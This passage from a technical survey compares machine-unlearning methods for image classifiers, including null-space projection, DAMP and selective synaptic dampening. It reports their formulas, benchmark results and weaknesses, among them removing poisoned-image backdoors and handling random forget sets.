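| Projected step | (0.4, 2.2) | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Ordinary step with the same effect on (5, 0) | (0.4, 1) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 2 |

Real activations are less tidy, which we can imitate by adding a third retained input, (3.4, 3.7). The retained inputs then use every direction at least a little, so no direction is left in the exact null space. But the main direction still accounts for over 99% of their total squared length, so most methods would protect only that direction and accept a small error. In this example, the projected step lowers the third input's output from 10.5 to 9.5.

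### Training inside the null space

In *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023) train on the forget set with projected gradients. Their loss lowers the probability of the correct label. It is also meant to even out the other predictions, but the printed formula has the wrong sign for that. They stop training when accuracy on the forget set falls to the accuracy on validation images or to the level of random guessing.

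They used this method to make an All-CNN forget 500 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 aeroplanes. The network then misclassified 9.9% of the forgotten images, compared with 9.3% for the retrained network. Unlearning took 88 seconds, while retraining took 1,021. The NTK shift could use only 1,500 of the 49,500 retained images and raised the error on the retain set to 3.5%, compared with 0.05% for the projected method. The membership inference attack is better evidence than forget error, which the stopping rule is likely to bring close to the retrained network's. The attack's AUC fell from 64% to 53%, close to guessing, even though the attacker had learned from dozens of original and retrained networks.

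Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration*, find the directions from 256 images per class. They relabel each forgotten image as the remaining class to which the original network gives the highest probability, then train on those labels with projected gradients. In an experiment with clothing pictures, training on random labels lowered accuracy on the retained classes from 93.6% to 86.3% without the projection, but only to about 93.3% with it.

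The new labels raised that accuracy to 95.2%. The retrained network also scored 95.2%, presumably because nine classes are easier to tell apart than ten, though Chen and colleagues present the gain over the original network as a benefit of their method. After they removed ten CIFAR-100 classes, their network scored 76.2% on the remaining classes, compared with 75.8% for the retrained network and 49.2% after Fisher forgetting.

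### Removing directions without training

One can also find the directions that the forget set uses and remove them from the weights. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, do this in a single edit, without gradients. They calculate a projection P_f from forgotten images and P_r from retained ones, then subtract what the two share. Instead of keeping or dropping each direction, they give it a weight

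λ = αs / ((α − 1)s + 1),

where s is the direction's share of the total squared length and α is a setting. At α = 100, a direction with a 1% share gets a weight of about 0.5.

The printed update is W ← W(I − P_f(I − P_r))ᵀ. The transpose reverses the order of the two projections, so the edit can change the outputs for retained inputs that have a component along the forget directions. In the two-dimensional example, where P_f projects onto (1, 0) and P_r onto (0.6, 0.8), the edit lowers the retained output for (3, 4) from 10 to 7.6. Without the transpose, that output would stay at 10 and the forget output would fall to 3.6 instead of 6.

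The method nevertheless works well with very little data. On ImageNet, Kodge and colleagues used 999 retained images, as many as there were retained classes. After unlearning, a vision transformer classified 0.2% of the forgotten class correctly, and its accuracy on the other classes fell from 80.0% to 78.5%. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) did slightly better with ten times as many retained images, but with 999 its retained accuracy dropped to 55.0%. Kodge and colleagues choose α separately for the two projections by trying many combinations and rewarding low accuracy on the forget set. This goal is suitable only when a whole class must be forgotten.

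The averages don't reflect the damage to similar classes. After the transformer forgot Tibetan terriers, its accuracy on the five breeds it most often confused with them fell from 80.8% to 54.4%. For VGG11, an older convolutional network, the drop was from 63.6% to 14.4%.

### DAMP

A recent method of this kind is DAMP (Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection), which Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, apply at five stages of a network. At each stage they average the activations of every class. They take the forgotten class's average, remove everything that a combination of the retained averages can reproduce, and scale the remainder to a unit vector q. The next layer's weights become

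W ← W(I − αqqᵀ).

Because q is perpendicular to every retained average, the edit does not change the layer's output for any of those averages. It can still change the outputs for individual retained images.

The strength α is larger in deeper layers, where activations are more specific to a class. To set it, Hatami and colleagues train a simple classifier at each stage to separate forgotten from retained images. They multiply 2a − 1, where a is the classifier's accuracy, by the stage number divided by five, and set α to zero if the result is negative. With 90% accuracy at the third stage, α is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

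The table shows percent test accuracy on the retained classes after forgetting one class, averaged over five choices of forgotten class. Both methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero in every case. CNN-5 is a small network with five convolutional layers.

| Network and data | Original | Retrained | DAMP | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.8 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 65.1 |
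| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 31.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 53.4 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 25.5 |
| CNN-5, CIFAR-10 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 94.1 |
| CNN-5, CIFAR-100 | 67.5 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 66.2 |
| CNN-5, Tiny-ImageNet | 54.9 | 54.9 | 50.4 | 54.8 |

DAMP stayed close to the retrained network everywhere except with CNN-5 on Tiny-ImageNet. When it had to forget ten classes there, its accuracy on the retained classes fell to 34.7%, compared with 54.9% for SSD. This is probably because CNN-5 has only 128 features before its final layer. The averages of 190 or more retained classes can span all 128 dimensions, which leaves no forget direction for DAMP to remove at that layer.

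DAMP beats SSD by a very large margin on the ResNet-18, but part of that margin may come from SSD's settings. In Kodge and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests on the same type of network, SSD's retained accuracy averaged 85.8% with a standard deviation of 25.8 points across classes, so it evidently did well on some classes and failed badly on others. Hatami and colleagues also use a slightly different shrinking formula, but the difference hardly matters at their settings, where a weight is divided by 26 instead of 25.

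DAMP's advantage is clearer when forgetting requests arrive one after another. Hatami and colleagues made CNN-5 forget nine CIFAR-10 classes in turn. With DAMP, accuracy on all the classes forgotten so far never exceeded 0.1%. With SSD, in seven of the nine rounds the network still classified over a third of the class it had just been made to forget correctly, and by the end its accuracy on all nine classes was 54.3%.

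Hatami and colleagues describe the rule for α as parameter-free, but they raised α by hand in some experiments, adding 3.0 to every value for a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet. At α = 1 the edit removes the forget direction completely, while an α above 3 reverses the direction's effect and more than doubles its size. The network then misclassifies the forgotten class but still contains information about it.

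### Rank and overlap

Every method that uses an SVD requires choosing how many directions to protect or remove. Protecting too few hurts performance on the retained data, but protecting too many leaves no room to forget. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which applies null-space projection to language models, sets a threshold because real activations may have no unused directions. *BARRIER* (2026) lets the user choose the number of forget directions.

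Thresholds from different papers are not directly comparable. Hoang and colleagues protect enough directions to cover 90% or 95% of the sum of the singular values, while Chen and colleagues require over 97% of the sum of their squares. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the first direction covers 91% of the sum and 99% of the sum of squares.

The right number depends on how much the two sets of activations overlap. Suppose the input to forget in the two-dimensional example is (4, 3) instead of (5, 0). Only 1.4 units of it then lie outside the retained direction, compared with 4 before, so lowering its output by 8 requires a weight change of length 5.7 instead of 2. This larger change shifts the output for the third retained input, (3.4, 3.7), by nearly 3 instead of 1. *CBD* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where a projection based only on retained text also removes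 much of the useful forgetting signal if the questions to forget and the questions to retain are worded alike.

Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, prove a minimum cost for removing several classes from the features that reach the final layer. To make the forgotten classes indistinguishable, a fixed linear edit must remove every direction in which their average features differ. If the features are scaled to have equal strength in all directions, the squared change in the retained classes' scores is at least

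‖P_U W_rᵀ‖²,

where P_U projects onto those directions and W_r contains the retained classes' final-layer weights. For a single retained class with weights (2, 1), removing the first feature costs at least 2² = 4. Across image, face and speaker recognition, with both a ResNet-18 and a transformer, the predicted costs closely matched the measured ones (R² between 0.93 and 1.00).

The limit applies only to edits that treat every input alike. Cai and colleagues avoid it by removing the directions mainly when an input looks like a forgotten class. After they removed ten speakers, a newly trained final layer recognised 92.4% of the retained recordings, compared with 80.9% when the same edit applied to every input. In both cases it recognised none of the forgotten recordings. However, the system must keep the original final-layer weights for the forgotten speakers to detect them. The method can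 also remove more than retraining would. In a test where 20 CIFAR-100 classes were forgotten, a new classifier could tell those classes apart with 76.5% accuracy using a retrained network's features, but only 3.8% using the edited features, compared with 5% for guessing.

### Doing without the retain set

Most of these methods need a representative sample of retained images. When Kodge and colleagues left dogs out of the sample and unlearned the cat class, accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 points.

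Hoang and colleagues store the decomposition of each layer's sum of xxᵀ over all the training data, which avoids keeping any images. On a deletion request, they subtract the forget set's contribution. This works for later requests only if earlier edits left the retained activations nearly unchanged. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) points out that stored activations can become outdated as the weights change. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) generates about 100 artificial examples per class to replace the retained data.

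*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) applies projection to audio as well as vision models. After finding the forget directions, it fine-tunes the last few layers so that the network itself stops producing them. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) uses projection to stop a new unlearning edit from interfering with earlier ones.

### When the forget set is a random sample

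The activations of a random sample have almost no directions of their own, because the sample contains the same kinds of images as the rest of the data. If DAMP were used to forget a random tenth of the cat images, their average activation would be nearly the same as that of the remaining cat images, and the difference would be mostly sampling noise. Kodge and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need to be modified for random subsets.

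Only two of the main methods have results for random samples. One is from *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2026). It learns a projection that keeps as much variation as possible in the retained features and as little as possible in the forgotten ones. The method inserts this projection before the final layer and leaves the other weights unchanged.

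| Method | What it projects | Training on the forget set | Forget sets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang and colleagues | Gradients, away from retained activations | Yes | Classes, part of a class, random samples |
| Chen and colleagues | Gradients, away from retained activations | Yes | Classes |
| Kodge and colleagues | Weights, away from forget directions | No | Classes |
| Hatami and colleagues (DAMP) | Weights, away from forget directions | No | Classes |
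| Cai and colleagues | Final features, depending on the input | No | Classes |
| Fang and colleagues | Final features, onto a learned subspace | Only the projection | Classes, random samples |

When Fang and colleagues' method was used to forget four of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes, its average gap from the retrained network was 0.85 points across accuracies and a membership inference attack. When it was used to forget a random 1% of the images, the average gap was 5.23 points. Accuracy on the forgotten images fell from 99.8% to 83.0%, still above the retrained network's 76.0%, while accuracy on the retained images fell from 99.6% to 92.7% and test accuracy from 74.6% to 68.1%. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a general loss of accuracy. The attack gave the same score, 64.5%, for the edited and retrained networks, and the average gap was still the smallest among the compared methods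 that had no access to retained images.

Hoang and colleagues report better results on an easier task. They removed four successive batches of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each containing 100 random images from every class. Error on the forgotten images was between 9.9% and 11.3%, compared with 9.5% to 9.7% after retraining, and error on the retained images never exceeded 0.01%. Their attack did little better than guessing. Changing the weights along the directions they leave unprotected is evidently enough to change the network's predictions on a few hundred images. But the stopping rule again helps produce the right error rate, and the edited and retrained networks could have the same error rate while misclassifying different images.

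## Shrinking the weights that matter most to the forgotten data

Projection methods remove directions that combine many weights. Foster and colleagues introduced selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which instead shrinks individual weights whose diagonal Fisher values are much larger on the forget set than on the whole training set. The edit involves no training, and it needs no retained images if the organisation stored the training set's Fisher values beforehand.

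### From pruning to dampening

F_f, F_r and F_D denote one weight's diagonal Fisher information on the forget set, the retain set and the whole training set. Foster and colleagues start from a crude rule that sets the weight to zero if F_f is above zero. This would erase nearly everything the model has learned along with the forget set, because almost every weight has some effect on the model's output for the forgotten images.

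They then add a threshold, α, and set the weight to zero only if F_f > αF_r. At α = 10, the weight has to matter more than ten times as much to the forget set as to the retain set. But pruning still treats a weight just above the threshold like one far above it. Protecting the retained data therefore takes a high α, which leaves many weights that hold information about the forget set untouched. The final version multiplies a selected weight by a factor β instead of deleting it:

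w ← βw if F_f > αF_D, where β = min(λF_D/F_f, 1).

The setting λ controls the strength of the dampening, and the minimum prevents a large λ from making weights grow.

This version also replaces F_r with F_D. Foster and colleagues explain that F_r changes with every deletion request, whereas an organisation can calculate F_D once and then discard the training data. But F_r can also be calculated without another pass through the training data. If the forget set is a fraction p of the training set, then F_D = pF_f + (1 − p)F_r, which can be solved for F_r. The two thresholds are close when p is small. A threshold of F_f = 10F_D is equivalent to F_f = 11F_r when the forget set is 1% of the data, but to F_f = 19F_r when it is 5%.

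The procedure only needs two lists of squared gradients, a comparison and a multiplication. *FiCABU* (2025) builds a processor for small devices around it.

### How far the selected weights shrink

The table shows the multiplier when α = 10 for three weights whose importance ratios, F_f/F_D, are 7.5, 11 and 25.

| Importance ratio | Pruning | SSD with λ = 1 | SSD with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
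| 11 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.40 |

Foster and colleagues' method is much closer to pruning than the derivation suggests. Every selected weight has a ratio above α, so β is always below λ/α. In their ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR images, where λ = 1 and α = 10, this limit is 0.1. A weight with a ratio of 9.9 therefore keeps its full value, while one with a ratio of 10.1 loses about 90% of it. For faces, they use λ = 0.1 and α = 50, which lowers the limit to 0.002, so selected weights are effectively pruned.

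Setting λ equal to α would remove the jump at the threshold, as the last column shows. Their search for good settings allowed α up to 100 but λ only up to 5, so it could not test this option for α above 5. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, found that λ made little difference in unlearning rockets from a ResNet-18, except at λ = 0, where accuracy dropped sharply. They suggest that a weight of exactly zero can act like a dead neuron. That is surprising, since the face settings work well despite leaving at most 0.2% of a selected weight.

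Shrinking a weight towards zero also assumes that it would have been near zero without the forget set. This is plausible for a network trained from scratch with weight decay, which pulls unused weights towards zero. In a pretrained network, a weight that isn't needed for the retained data would instead stay near its pretrained value.

### Forgetting a whole class

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on five classes of CIFAR-100 and five of CIFAR-20, using a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer with 85 million weights. They tuned α and λ on only two of the classes and used much the same settings for the rest. In 17 of the 20 experiments, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to exactly zero. In 19 of them, accuracy on the retained classes fell by less than three percentage points or rose slightly.

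The table compares two successes and two failures on CIFAR-100, with results in percent. The fine-tuned network had five more epochs of training on the retain set.

| Network and class | Measure | Original | Retrained | Fine-tuned | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, rocket | Retain accuracy | 76.3 | 72.8 | 64.1 | 74.5 |
| | Forget accuracy | 80.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Judged members | 93.4 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
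| ResNet-18, baby | Retain accuracy | 76.4 | 73.1 | 64.0 | 44.1 |
| | Forget accuracy | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Judged members | 92.6 | 2.4 | 24.5 | 5.4 |
| Vision Transformer, rocket | Retain accuracy | 88.9 | 90.1 | 80.8 | 88.9 |
| | Forget accuracy | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| | Judged members | 94.4 | 3.2 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| Vision Transformer, lamp | Retain accuracy | 88.8 | 90.1 | 80.3 | 89.1 |
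| | Forget accuracy | 97.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 36.9 |
| | Judged members | 95.6 | 2.3 | 11.8 | 0.4 |

To forget rockets, SSD changed only 1.7% of the ResNet-18's weights, or about 190,000, whereas Fisher forgetting changes every weight.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks. Five more epochs on the retained images should not lower a network's accuracy on those classes by 12 points, so the learning rate was probably too high. A fairer comparison is with retraining on random wrong labels for the forget set. That method scored 73.3% on the retained classes after forgetting rockets, but the membership inference attack still classified 29.6% of the rockets as training data. The retrained ResNet-18s are more than three points less accurate than the originals, despite having one class fewer to learn, so closeness to their retain accuracy is not a good measure of success here.

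On the class "baby", SSD damaged the whole network because α = 10 was too low. Raising α to 20 restored retain accuracy to 73.0% and still removed the class completely. On the class "lamp", SSD instead removed too little, and the Vision Transformer still recognised over a third of the lamps. The same network kept 53.5% accuracy on CIFAR-20's electrical devices, a class that includes lamps.

In both Vision Transformer cases, the attack classified under 2% of the forgotten images as training data. The attack measures how spread out the network's predictions are, so it evidently detected a loss of confidence rather than a loss of knowledge. Zero accuracy does not prove forgetting either. Hatami and colleagues point out that suppressing a class in the final layer can produce it.

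Foster and colleagues also tested SSD on face recognition, making a ResNet-18 forget one of 105 celebrities at a time. Averaged over five celebrities, accuracy on the forgotten face fell from 97.8% to zero, while accuracy on the others stayed at 98.4%.

### A version that needs no labels

SSD uses empirical Fisher values, which it calculates from the gradient of the loss at the correct label. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, point out that the labels may not be available. For example, a company might want to remove any influence that copyrighted pictures had on a model without knowing how they were labelled, or even whether they were in the training data.

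Their loss-free version measures importance by how strongly a weight affects the size of the network's output. If f(x) is the list of outputs for image x, the importance of a weight w is the average over N images of

|∂‖f(x)‖²/∂w|.

The squared length ‖f(x)‖² combines all the outputs into one number, so each image needs only one gradient. The rest of SSD stays the same.

Suppose a network gives outputs (3, 1), and increasing a weight changes them at a rate of (0.2, −0.1). The derivative of the sum of the squared outputs is 2 × (3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1) = 1. For a second weight with a rate of (0.1, −0.3), the two contributions cancel and the importance is zero. But changing this weight moves the two class scores in opposite directions, which can alter the prediction. The measure can therefore overlook weights that matter.

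The true Fisher does not use the correct labels, so missing labels are not a good reason to give up Fisher information. A better argument for the loss-free version is that the empirical Fisher depends heavily on how well the network fits each image. When the probability of the correct label rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the squared gradient falls by a factor of about 100. Two classes can therefore rely on a weight equally but have very different importance ratios because the network fits one of them better. The loss-free measure avoids this problem if f(x) is the network's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities.

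The two versions also need different thresholds. If a weight's gradients are four times as large on the forget set as on the full training set, SSD's ratio is 16 because it squares the gradients, while the loss-free version's ratio is 4. At α = 10, only SSD would select the weight.

The table shows how the loss-free version responds to α when a ResNet-18 forgets rockets, with λ = 1 and all results in percent.

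| α | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Judged members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 75.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 76.3 | 71.9 | 29.4 |

Any α from 5 to 25 works well, but results worsen sharply outside this range. At α = 1 the network loses most of its knowledge, and at α = 50 it still recognises nearly nine in ten of the rockets that the original recognised. The loss-free version also avoids one of SSD's failures. With α = 10, it made the Vision Transformer forget lamps completely, and the model still scored 89.0% on the other classes.

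### Choosing α automatically

For the original SSD, Schoepf and colleagues found that the useful range of α was about 10 to 80 when a ResNet-18 had to forget rockets as a whole class, but only 5 to 25 when it had to forget the same images as a subclass of vehicles. Published values of α are therefore poor guides for a new task, although researchers do reuse them. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), for instance, uses α = 10 and λ = 1 for forget sets of a single record. The published values can also be unclear, since the original paper gives α = 5 for the Vision Transformer's class results, while the loss-free paper reprints the same results with α = 10.

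Adaptive SSD, the method that Schoepf and colleagues propose, fixes λ at 1 and chooses the share of weights to shrink instead of the threshold. It sorts the weights by importance ratio and sets α at the percentile

100 − log(1 + 100k/N),

where k is the number of examples to forget and N the number in the training set. With natural logarithms, forgetting 1% of the data shrinks the top 0.69% of weights, and forgetting 10% shrinks the top 2.4%. The share grows slowly because similar examples are likely to depend on some of the same weights. This is an assumption, as is the logarithm, which Schoepf and colleagues base on the observation that most data sets contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones.

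When all the ratios are low, the threshold also falls and the dampening becomes mild. For example, a selected weight with a ratio of 1.5 keeps two thirds of its value. The method can therefore shrink weights gradually, which the original settings rule out.

Adaptive SSD fixed all three serious failures in class forgetting. When the baby class was removed from the ResNet-18, the model scored 76.1% on the retained classes instead of 44.1%. The Vision Transformer's accuracy fell to zero on both lamps and electrical devices, the classes it was meant to forget. In the other tests, adaptive SSD usually lowered accuracy on the retained classes by a point or less, although the drop was three points when natural scenes were removed from the ResNet-18.

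### When only part of a class must go

Subclass forgetting is a harder test because the correct accuracy on the forgotten data is usually above zero. The table shows a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on each forgotten CIFAR-20 subclass.

| Subclass | Original | Retrained | Fine-tuned | SSD | Loss-free | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 87.0 | 80.0 | 66.5 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Lamp | 72.7 | 23.0 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
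| Mushroom | 72.2 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rocket | 79.3 | 10.7 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Sea | 96.3 | 91.5 | 82.7 | 75.4 | 18.1 | 34.2 |

All three dampening methods remove too much in every row. The retrained network still recognises 80% of babies as people, but after SSD the network recognises fewer than 10%, an example of the Streisand effect. Schoepf and colleagues describe adaptive SSD's result on sea images as stronger unlearning, but it is further than SSD's from the retrained network's 91.5%.

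Fine-tuning comes closest in all five rows but loses about ten points of accuracy on the retained data, while SSD loses at most about three. The ideal edit would match the fine-tuned network's accuracy on the forgotten images and the dampened network's accuracy on the rest.

On the Vision Transformer, SSD with α = 25 came much closer to the retrained network's accuracy on babies (94.1%, compared with 93.2% after retraining) and the sea (97.1%, compared with 95.1%). Both required only a small change, since the original network scored 96.4% and 99.2%. On the other three subclasses, SSD again reduced accuracy too much, to 17 to 20 points below the retrained network's. Adaptive SSD reduced accuracy on babies to 40.7%.

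### The starting network matters

SSD involves no random choices, so Foster and colleagues report its results on classes and subclasses with a standard deviation of zero. But they started from one trained network each time, and a network trained with a different random seed can respond differently. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained 75 ResNet-18s for each experiment and applied the same unlearning methods to all of them.

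They also found that a fault in the public code for SSD and its loss-free version biased the importance scores and made the results depend on chance. Squaring the summed gradient of each shuffled batch, a shortcut that van de Ven found in other software, would cause both problems. The table gives typical standard deviations between starting networks for class forgetting, in percentage points, calculated from the average variances that Lanyon and colleagues report.

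| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| SSD, corrected | 21.3 | 9.6 |
| Loss-free, original code | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Loss-free, corrected | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With differences this large, testing SSD on a single network gives little evidence of how well it works. Lanyon and colleagues estimate that measuring the corrected version's average forget accuracy to within half a point would take about 7,000 trained networks. This instability may also explain why other researchers' results for SSD vary so much from class to class.

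Correcting the code made SSD's forgetting much less reliable. However, Lanyon and colleagues kept the old settings, and the corrected scores may need a different α. The same correction made the loss-free version extremely consistent, so this evidence suggests that the loss-free version is the safer choice for forgetting a class.

### Removing errors and poisoned data

Some people want to unlearn data because the data is wrong, rather than private. Schoepf and colleagues tested adaptive SSD on records from an online retailer, using small networks that predicted whether a delivery would be early, on time or late. They randomly changed between 0.25% and 10% of the training labels, trained the networks on the altered data, then unlearned the changed records. With 1% of the labels wrong, unlearning raised the largest network's test accuracy from 86.0% to 86.6%, compared with 86.8% for retraining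 and 86.2% for one epoch of fine-tuning. With 10% wrong, unlearning lowered accuracy to 82.5%.

These figures are hard to interpret because the wrong labels did not harm the original networks. For all three network sizes, test accuracy before unlearning was higher with 10% wrong labels than with 1%. With 5% wrong labels, the unlearned networks also scored higher than the retrained ones. The benefit may therefore come from shrinking weights in general rather than from removing the wrong labels.

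In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study a more realistic problem, in which the developer has found only some of the bad data. They poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by whitening a few pixels in the bottom right corner and labeling them class zero. A network trained on these images learns a backdoor and assigns any picture with the white patch to that class. They did the same to 1% of CIFAR-100, then gave each unlearning method a list of between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images.

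Retraining without the listed images did not help until the list contained at least 80% of the poisoned images, because the new network learned the same backdoor from the rest. SSD removed the backdoor when the list contained only 10% of them, or 50 images on CIFAR-10. It also worked with short lists on a data set of medical tissue scans.

A short list of poisoned images can be enough. Suppose that only the poisoned images use a certain weight, and that they make up 1% of the training set. The weight's F_D is then 1% of its average squared gradient on the poisoned images. If the listed images are typical of the poison, the importance ratio is about 100 whether the list has 50 images or 500. SSD then shrinks the weight, and because it does not train on the remaining data, the model cannot relearn the backdoor.

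In doing this, SSD lowered accuracy on clean images by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, while the other methods lost no accuracy. Part of the drop may come from how Goel and colleagues chose the settings. They gave equal weight to validation accuracy and to the share of listed images whose predicted class changed, so they would choose a setting that lowered accuracy by nine points if it changed the predictions for another ten percent of the listed images.

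In a second kind of manipulation, Goel and colleagues took two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and gave half the images of each the other's label. SSD did not reduce the resulting confusion at all, even with a full list of the mislabelled images. A few weights had importance ratios of around 800 for the poisoned images, while the highest ratio for the swapped labels was below 200. These ratios suggest that SSD failed because confusion between cats and dogs involves many weights that the network also needs for telling animals apart, whereas a backdoor depends on a few weights that link the patch to a class. The number of bad images does not explain the difference in results, because SSD also failed on CIFAR-100, where both manipulations affected 1% of the training set.

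### Resetting weights and training them again

Other methods select weights in a similar way but reset them, then repair the network with further training. *DeepClean* (Shi, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023) uses the rule from the second step of SSD's derivation, setting a weight to zero if F_f/F_r exceeds a threshold. It then freezes the other weights and trains the zeroed ones on the retain set. This lets each zeroed weight settle at a value that suits the retained data, even one far from zero, but the organisation has to keep those data.

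RELOAD, by Newatia, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, reverses SSD's data requirements. SSD needs the forget set at the time of the edit but can do without the retain set. RELOAD needs the retain set but lets the organisation delete the forget set as soon as the request arrives. Its only record of the deleted data is g_D, the gradient of the total loss, which the organisation saves at the end of training. Subtracting the retain set's gradient from g_D gives the forget set's gradient, g_f. The method then takes three steps:

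1. Move the weights once in the direction of g_f, which raises the loss on the forget set.
2. For each weight, calculate (|g_f| + ε)/(|g_D| + ε), where ε is a small constant, and replace the weights with the lowest values by fresh starting values.
3. Train the whole network on the retain set until it converges.

RELOAD's second step selects weights with a low ratio, whereas SSD selects those with a high one. Newatia and colleagues argue that a small gradient means that training has already fitted the weight well to the forget set. But a weight that the forget set never uses also has a gradient of zero, and the formula does not distinguish the two cases. Gradients can also cancel. If two forgotten images have gradients of +1 and −1 for some weight, their sum is zero and RELOAD is likely to reset the weight. SSD squares the gradients before averaging, so the same weight counts as important.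 RELOAD probably resets many weights that have little to do with the forget set and relies on the final training to restore them.

That training nevertheless gives good results. When the forget set was 100 images from one class of CIFAR-100, RELOAD's accuracy on them was within 3.4 points of the retrained network's. Fisher forgetting's accuracy differed from it by 10.7 points, and SSD's by 68.7. SSD must have made the network misclassify nearly all of those images, because even methods that barely change the network differed by less than 30 points.

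RELOAD also removed a backdoor created by 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images when Newatia and colleagues had identified only ten of them. This is surprising because its last step trains on the other 90. In Goel and colleagues' tests, retraining from scratch failed with equally few poisoned images. Perhaps a network that already classifies the images correctly is less likely to learn the patch than one trained from scratch, but the experiment does not establish this. On CIFAR-100, the method that copies an incompetent "teacher" network did better than RELOAD, though it took much more computation.

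### Repeated requests and the missing guarantee

An organisation that regularly receives deletion requests has to apply SSD repeatedly. Foster and colleagues expect one stored set of F_D values to serve for many requests, because each edit changes few weights. They say the only error an outdated F_D could cause is protecting weights the network no longer needs. But when some weights shrink, the network may come to depend more on others. The stored values would then understate how much those other weights matter, and a later edit could damage them.

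The damage also accumulates. If every request changed a different 1.7% of the weights, ten requests would change 17%. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that without a repair step, SSD can handle only a limited number of requests before accuracy on the retained data suffers. Repairing the network or updating F_D would require the retained data, which SSD allows the organisation to discard. When Hatami and colleagues tested successive requests, the main weakness was incomplete forgetting rather than lost accuracy.

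Neither SSD nor its adaptive version has a guarantee for even a single request. SSD adds no noise, and its formula for β does not involve what retraining would produce, so it cannot have a certificate like those for Newton steps. Dampening is also reversible in principle, since a weight reduced to a tenth of its former value keeps its sign, and anyone who knew the factor could restore the original value.

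## Why random data forgetting is hard for these methods

SSD needs weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data, and Fisher forgetting works best when such weights exist. There are hardly any for a random sample, because it contains the same kinds of images as the rest of the training set and the network uses the same weights for both. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this and leave random subsets to future work because of the "significant overlap in parameter importance".

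### How little importance a random sample has of its own

If the forget set is a fraction p of the training set and supplies a share s of a weight's total squared gradient, the weight's importance ratio, F_f/F_D, is s/p. When only a forgotten class uses the weight, s is 1 and the ratio is 1/p. For a random sample, s is p on average, so the ratio averages 1.

Chance moves the ratio away from 1, with a standard deviation of

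c √((1 − p)/k),

where k is the number of forgotten images and c measures how unevenly the training images use the weight (the standard deviation of their squared gradients divided by the mean). In a well-fitted network c can be large, because most images have tiny gradients and a few have big ones. But even if c is 10, the ratios for a random 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images will mostly lie within about 0.13 of 1.

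Fisher forgetting takes its noise from the retain set's Fisher information alone, which is

F_r = F_D (1 − s)/(1 − p).

For a random tenth of the data and a ratio of 1.13, F_r is 1.4% lower than F_D, so noise scaled by F^(−1/4) is only 0.4% larger than it would be with the forget set included. Forgetting a whole class can change the noise much more. If the class makes up a tenth of the data but 90% of a weight's squared gradient comes from it, F_r is a ninth of F_D for that weight. The noise is then 73% larger, or three times as large with the steeper F^(−1/2) scaling.

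With a random forget set, the noise is almost the same whichever images the network is supposed to forget. Enough noise can still hide the difference between the original and retrained weights, but it will damage the network's performance on the retained images about as much as on the forgotten ones.

### A ceiling on SSD's importance ratio

SSD also runs into a limit that has nothing to do with chance. F_r is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. Since F_D = pF_f + (1 − p)F_r, F_D is at least pF_f, and

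F_f/F_D ≤ 1/p = |D|/|D_f|,

where |D| and |D_f| are the sizes of the training set and the forget set. A weight reaches this ceiling only if no retained image uses it at all. The same limit applies to the loss-free version, which averages absolute values instead of squares.

SSD selects a weight when its ratio exceeds α, so the forget set must contribute more than a fraction αp of the weight's total squared gradient. The table shows this threshold for α = 10.

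| Forget set | Highest possible ratio | Share of squared gradient needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 50,000 images (0.2%) | 500 | over 2% |
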